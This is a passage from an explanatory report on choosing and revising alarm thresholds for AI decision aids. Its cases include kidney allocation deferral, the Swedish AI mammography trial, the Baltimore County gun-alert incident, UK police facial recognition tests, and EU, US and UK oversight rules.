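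Reviewers can also lose skill while working with an AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a threshold that suited reviewers in the first year may be too low by the third year.

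### When users set the threshold

Some systems let each user adjust the threshold. Users may know about local conditions that the vendor does not, but may still be unable to work out the right setting. Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen tested this in 1998, and Botzer and colleagues report that people who adjusted their own thresholds performed nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, although about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction. The good overall result is only partly reassuring, because a moderate error in the threshold often has little effect on performance. An official who moves the threshold the wrong way during an emergency could do far more harm.

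Botzer and colleagues then tested which information helps people set thresholds. They asked 72 engineering students to run an imaginary factory in which a detector marked each product as faulty or intact. The students knew how common faults were and the payoff for each outcome, and they could change the threshold after every ten products. One group also saw the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. Another saw how likely a product was to be faulty after each kind of signal. No group found the best settings, but the students who saw how likely a fault was after each signal came closest.

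Users can compare these probabilities with p\* without first adjusting for the base rate. The display should also give the probability for the weakest alarms, which shows whether the threshold is in the right place.

People also tend to choose thresholds that are too moderate, whether the best threshold is high or low. Extreme thresholds are needed when events are rare or when one kind of error is much worse than the other, so this tendency does the most harm in the cases that worry officials most.

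Users may still want to keep control of the threshold. Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier study of forecasting software in which people were more satisfied when they could change the forecasting model, but their results did not improve overall because some chose worse models. An agency could offer a few tested settings instead of letting users choose any threshold, and show how many alarms and misses to expect with each.

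### Graded alarms and deferral

Unlike a yes-or-no flag, a graded alarm has several levels, and each level can trigger a different response. With the same hydrologist, the town's best rule is:

| Probability of a flood | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.23% | Do nothing |
| 0.23% to 26% | Ask the hydrologist |
| Above 26% | Evacuate without a review |

The town should evacuate without the hydrologist's review when the probability of a flood is above 26%. The hydrologist wrongly dismisses one flood in 20, and above 26% the floods that a review would cause the town to miss cost more than the evacuations it would prevent. If the hydrologist never made a mistake, the threshold would be 99%. If a review delayed the evacuation, the threshold would be lower than 26%.

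*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they search. They can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but then they pass over patients with higher priority.

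The system estimates the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treated passing over patients unnecessarily as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and risking its loss. By the formula for p\*, coordinators should then leave the sequence when the chance that no one will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers is above 0.5/1.5, or one in three.

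Two simple models each give a range for this probability, based on a 99% confidence interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold, so a range of 30% to 40% produces no recommendation. If neither model makes a recommendation, or the two disagree, the system defers the case.

The system decided on 93.5% of the 21,574 kidneys in the test and deferred the other 6.5%. But the researchers used a more complex model in place of human reviewers, so the test does not show that experts would do well on the deferred cases. A wide range often means there were few similar kidneys in the past, in which case a coordinator may have little relevant experience either.

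Of the discarded kidneys that scored better on a standard quality index, the system flagged 70% as candidates for faster placement. Surgeons could still have refused these kidneys, so the figure does not estimate how many would have reached a patient.

Pollack and colleagues also considered when a system should depart from past practice. Their models learned from what coordinators and surgeons had done, which was not always right. For example, doctors may avoid kidneys from donors with high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, even though the cause can be a temporary injury. The researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the models' rules with 20 publications. The agent could recommend keeping a rule, reviewing it further or considering the opposite action. Data on past decisions alone could not have revealed such mistakes, so a departure needs outside evidence. It also needs a person's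 approval, because an AI agent can misread a medical paper.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of such a division of labour comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

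Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women wrongly recalled | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | – | 12% fewer |
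| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The workload figure comes from earlier interim results. The fall in cancers between screenings was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that AI-supported reading prevents such cancers. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is no worse than reading without AI, even though halving the number of readers for most women might well have made it worse.

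The AI never cleared a woman on its own. A low score reduced the number of radiologists from two to one, so a person could still find a cancer that the AI had underrated. The AI effectively decided how much checking each case would get, which is much safer than dropping a case because of a low score.

The trial tested all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the scores, the marked areas or the way radiologists spent the time they saved. An agency that copied only the cut in staff would have no reason to expect the same results.

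### The Baltimore County gun alert

In the Baltimore County case, people caught the AI's mistake, but armed police came anyway. The county's school district began using Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023, and the software now searches images from thousands of school cameras. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and forward some alerts to the district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it.

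Filtering flags before forwarding them is a sensible design when the flagging threshold is low. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls.

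On 20 October 2025 the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a crisp packet while sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
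| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police confronted Allen at gunpoint 17 minutes or more after the cancellation.

The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General's report found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that the grounds were clear.

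The principal had no authority to validate or cancel an alert. The district sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes" and expects them to contact its central safety staff with any concerns. But the principal could still call an officer, and that call bypassed the review. The school officer and the precinct then acted on a report from a principal, which probably seemed far more reliable than an unreviewed AI alert. Neither appears to have checked whether the alert was still active. The report also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

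After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the correction took 38 minutes to go out through the same system. A correction in Baltimore County took two minutes, but the one person about to act on the alert did not see it. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they might have told.

The investigators found that the software had responded to the position and movement of Allen's hand rather than to the packet alone. They found no evidence of racial bias and noted that the software considers objects, not race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that ignores race can still make more errors for some groups than others, and only comparing false alarms across groups could settle the question. The investigators could not verify that staff had received training before the system went live, because the district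 provided no attendance logs.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four at gunpoint, and that Omnilert was negligent. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes their claim that the district used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The complaint also says that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. No court has ruled on these claims. The 99% figure seems to count every alert that did not need the police as a false positive, although Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

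The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Training will help, but people under stress will sometimes overlook a message. If one in every 1,000 cancelled alerts still reached the police, a system that produced 3,000 cancelled alerts would cause about three needless armed responses.

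Changing who gets the alert and when would be safer. The district could notify principals only after its safety staff have finished their review, which took two minutes in this case. If principals need to know sooner so they can lock the doors, the software could stamp "cancelled" across the image, including any copy opened later. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its *Omnilert* page that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also wants responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Those changes would have given the precinct a chance to stop the response during the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival.

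## Testing and revising a threshold in use

After using a threshold for a year or two, an agency will want to adjust it based on experience. That experience can easily mislead, because staff learn a lot about the cases that set off warnings and little about the rest, their own actions change the outcomes, and real events may be too rare to show a pattern.

### Counting the misses

Officials can easily tell when a warning system has missed a flood, but nobody reports a smuggled load that got through customs. Customs officers search the lorries that score above the threshold, so they learn about each false alarm the same day but never learn about most misses. An agency that relies on its own records will see nearly all the harm from a low threshold and little of the harm from a high one, so it will tend to set the threshold too high.

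Officials should check a random sample of the cases below the threshold to see what it misses. Suppose an AI system scores 10,000 lorries a month at a port. Officers search the 500 that score above the threshold and find 60 smuggled loads. They then search a random 400 of the other 9,500 and find four more.

**estimated loads below the threshold = (4 / 400) × 9,500 = 95**

The system therefore flags about 60 of 155 loads, a hit rate of 39%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four finds. The number of loads below the threshold could plausibly be from 26 to 240, which would put the hit rate between 20% and 70%. Still, the officers had no estimate before the sample.

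At the costs used earlier for the port, p\* for a search is 2%. Only about 1% of the lorries below the threshold carry smuggled goods, so searching them all would be a waste. But lorries just below the threshold are probably riskier than average, so officers should sample them more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. If clearly more than 2% of the lorries just below the threshold carry smuggled goods, the port should lower its threshold.

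Random checks also burden people who have given no cause for suspicion. The police can't raid homes at random, though a port may search lorries that way. An agency can instead plant known cases, for example by sending lorries with dummy loads through the port and counting how many the system flags. This also works better when events are so rare that a random sample would probably contain none.

### Successes that look like false alarms

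If police visit a man who is planning an attack and he gives up the plan, their files will show a warning and no attack. A patient who gets antibiotics early because of a warning may never develop sepsis. In both cases a true warning is recorded as a false alarm, so the system appears less accurate the more often the response works. If developers then train the next version on those records, it will learn that the same signs are harmless.

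A silent trial before use avoids this, but it has to last long enough to include a useful number of events. If the system catches 75% of the events in a trial with 50 of them, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 87%. If the event occurs in one case in 100, a trial needs about 5,000 cases to include 50 events. Withholding a warning can also be indefensible if the system reports a grave and likely danger. The agency should decide beforehand when staff may disclose warnings during the trial, and analyse those cases separately.

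Analysts can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, which are nearly alike except that staff acted on the first group. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients who score just above its threshold, and 20 of them develop sepsis. Of 1,000 untreated patients just below it, 50 do. Without treatment, about 50 of the first group would probably have developed sepsis too, so about 30 of the 980 apparent false alarms were probably cases that treatment prevented. If p\* for treatment were 4%, officials who relied on the 2% sepsis rate among treated patients would wrongly conclude that they should raise the threshold.

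### What rare events can show

An unsafe threshold can go a year without a miss. If an event has probability r in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Seeing no events in n cases is therefore still compatible with a rate of up to about **3/n**. If the port's officers had found nothing in their 400 random searches, the smuggling rate below the threshold could still have been 0.75%, or about 71 loads in 9,500 lorries.

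A count of zero can be very informative when n is large. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from facial recognition. By the 3/n rule, the arrest rate was probably below 1 in 167,000. The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, made 962 arrests in a year from just over three million faces. At that rate, the rail police would have made about 160 arrests. Chance cannot explain that gap, but the gap doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, since far fewer wanted people may have passed the rail police's cameras.

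A single vivid event can distort judgement more than a shortage of data does. If a system catches 45 of 50 events and then misses one, its observed hit rate falls from 90% to 88%, which hardly justifies a new threshold. Yet agencies often move their thresholds after one disaster, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. One event can justify a large change if it exposes a specific fault, such as a broken gauge or a rule that no real case could satisfy. Otherwise the agency should ask whether the total number of misses is surprising. At its best threshold, the river town expects between two and three missed floods per 1,000 storms. Chance alone would produce five or more about one time in nine, but seven or more only about one time in 65.

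An agency can test a threshold only if it wrote down what it expected. Staff should also record the probability they had and their reasons for acting or waiting at the time of each decision, because people who know how a case ended tend to remember the evidence as clearer than it was.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. They include floods that nobody warned of but that stopped just short of houses, and false alarms that somebody cancelled at the last moment. An agency that stores every score can also replay old cases at other thresholds and count the hits and false alarms each would have produced. To do this, it needs to know the outcomes of cases below the old threshold. The replay cannot show how smugglers or residents would have reacted to a new threshold.

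### British police cameras at five thresholds

British police used such a replay to test their live facial recognition cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test, which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran for two police forces. In 2022 about 400 people, mostly hired extras and police cadets, served as planted cases, each walking past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. The laboratory kept them off the live watchlists and later replayed the video against its own lists. It counted how often the software recognised participants when their photographs were on the list. To measure false matches, it used a list of about 178,000 other people's photographs, so any match to a participant had to be wrong.

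| Match threshold | Passes recognised | False matches in about 4,000 passes | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers accounted for 29% of the passes but two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. The difference between groups was statistically significant at 0.56 and 0.58 but not at 0.60 or above. Mansfield recommended using at least 0.60 where possible. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same results as confirming significant race and sex biases that police could only mitigate through the settings.

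Neither reading is wrong, but a non-significant result from six people is weak evidence of equal treatment. The absence of false matches at 0.64 is also weak evidence. By the 3/n rule, the false match rate against the large list could still be as high as 0.075%. Even that limit is too low, because the rule assumes independent cases and these were 400 people passing repeatedly. One person produced both false matches at 0.62.

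The Metropolitan Police chose a threshold of 0.64 for live facial recognition. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of the cameras up to 16 October, all at that threshold. In about 295 deployments, the cameras scanned roughly 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,900 alerts, of which the force confirmed 17 as false. The false alarm ratio was about 0.6% of alerts, and the false alarm rate was about 1 in 270,000 faces scanned. There were 12 false alerts in 2025, according to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), but the cameras scanned far fewer faces that year. The rate was about four per million in both years, so the increase in false alerts is no reason to change the threshold.

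The force also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were false, the false alarm ratio would be about 2.3%, which is still low but four times the official figure, so it matters how the force counts unconfirmed alerts.

The log doesn't record wanted people whom the cameras missed. If the software recognised 79% of them, as in the test, it missed about 770. The real number may well be higher, because the test used photographs taken the same day, whereas police photographs can be years old, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Planting volunteers is a much better way to check than taking a random sample, which would include very few missed people because 770 among 4.6 million is about one in 6,000.

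These figures allow a rough comparison of thresholds. The force's watchlist has about 18,000 images, a tenth of the number in the test, so it should produce about a tenth as many false matches per face. On that assumption, lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have found about 220 more wanted people and added more than 1,100 false alerts. That is about five false alerts for each extra person found, so the change would make sense only if missing a wanted person were more than five times as bad as a false alert. Some people would accept that tradeoff, since an officer looks at each match before acting and most false alerts should lead to nothing worse than a short conversation.

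However, the BBC reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, although four of the ten were not stopped. If 30% of the people scanned had been Black and the software had been equally likely to falsely flag anyone, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black would have been about 0.2%. A watchlist with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern without any fault in the software, but the harm to people wrongly stopped would be the same. The disparity is a good argument for keeping the higher threshold, and for publishing false alerts by ethnic group over several years, until there are enough to analyse.

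A correct match does not show that a stop was worthwhile. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). All 86 alerts were hits if the aim was to detect registered offenders, but only seven were known hits if the aim was to detect offenders breaking the rules. According to the same announcement, fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months, and crime there fell by 10.5%. If the cameras deterred offenders, some of their success would appear as fewer alerts. But a comparison with the previous year cannot separate deterrence from other causes, so the police would need to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

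### When the same number means something else

The hit rate and false alarm rate measured for a threshold such as 0.64 apply only to the model, population and sensor used in the test. If any of these changes, the agency has to test the threshold again, even if it stays at 0.64.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another company's software on the same footage. Police have used thresholds of around 55 on this software's scale. A threshold of 60 looks equivalent to 0.60 on the older software, but it produced two false matches instead of ten and recognised slightly more volunteers. A force that switched software and kept "60" would have changed its policy without deciding to. Police will soon face this problem when searching stored photographs, because the Home Office plans to offer forces a new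 algorithm for these searches in 2027.

A threshold's false alarm rate depends on the size of the watchlist as well as on who is in the crowd. At a threshold of 50, the newer software would wrongly flag about one in 375 Black women when checking faces against a watchlist of 18,000 images, but about one in 3,700 with a list of 1,800. National police guidance suggests a false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, so the laboratory judged the same threshold unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one. Even that limit is very loose for a large force. At 1 in 1,000, the 4.6 million faces the Metropolitan Police scanned would have produced 4,600 false alerts, more than 60% of all its alerts.

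Extreme heat disabled the cameras in Cardiff during the 2022 test, and police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces appeared smaller and at more of an angle, and the software recognised significantly fewer people. Mansfield restored its accuracy by changing the settings that decide which faces the software examines. In London, a similar change helped raise the overall share of passes recognised from 85% to 89%, but also increased false matches from ten to twelve. The match threshold stayed at 0.60 throughout.

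After any such change, the agency should run stored cases through the new system, recalibrate its scores and find the score that corresponds to p\*. It should also run the old and new versions side by side for a while, with staff acting only on the old one's output.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes some systems for policing, border control and emergency dispatch. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret or disregard their output, and stop them. The article also warns against relying too much on AI output. For systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border agencies from this requirement if they consider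 it disproportionate.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, European lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not require a documented threshold. Other parts of the Act require providers to document their main design choices and state how accurate a system is, and this documentation may well reveal a default threshold. But those parts don't require an official to explain why that threshold suits local base rates and costs.

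In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce testing before use, written impact assessments, continued monitoring, operator training and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless it obtains a waiver. The impact assessment must cover expected benefits, possible harms and plans for reassessment, so it would be a natural place for an agency to justify its threshold, but the memorandum does not require this. The memorandum does not bind state or local bodies such as Baltimore County's schools. The memorandum and the AI Act both exclude national security uses, so neither covers missile warning.

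British police are outside both regimes. According to the London Assembly motion, the High Court recently found the Metropolitan Police's policy compatible with human rights law. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a specific law, independent bias tests, a code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement does not mention match thresholds. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but said that practice differs between forces and asked how national technical standards would emerge. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

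### The threshold record

An agency can keep a written record of its threshold without waiting for a law to require it. One page is enough, and the river town's record might look like this.

| Entry | The town's record |
|---|---|
| **Event** | River water enters homes within 24 hours |
| **Action** | Order all 5,000 residents to evacuate |
| **Probability** | 2%, after calibration on local storms |
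| **Score and system** | 1.34 on the current model, with the present river gauges |
| **Assumed costs** | £1 million for a needless evacuation; £50 million more for a missed flood than for evacuating in time |
| **Source of the base rate** | 1% of storms, from records of this river and similar ones |
| **Expected results per 1,000 storms** | 7 or 8 floods caught, 2 or 3 missed, 89 false alarms |
| **Who may override it** | The emergency manager, in either direction, with written reasons at the time |
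| **Review date** | Every March, and before any change of model, gauges or area covered |

The town's record of a threshold should name the action it applies to, so that people don't reuse it for a different decision, such as closing a road. The record should list the probability and the score separately, because a new model changes only the score, while a new estimate of the harm from false alarms and missed events changes both. If the emergency manager overrides the threshold, the town should still record what the system recommended and what happened. Frequent overrides in the same direction may mean that the threshold is wrong, or that the manager weighs the two errors differently from the council.
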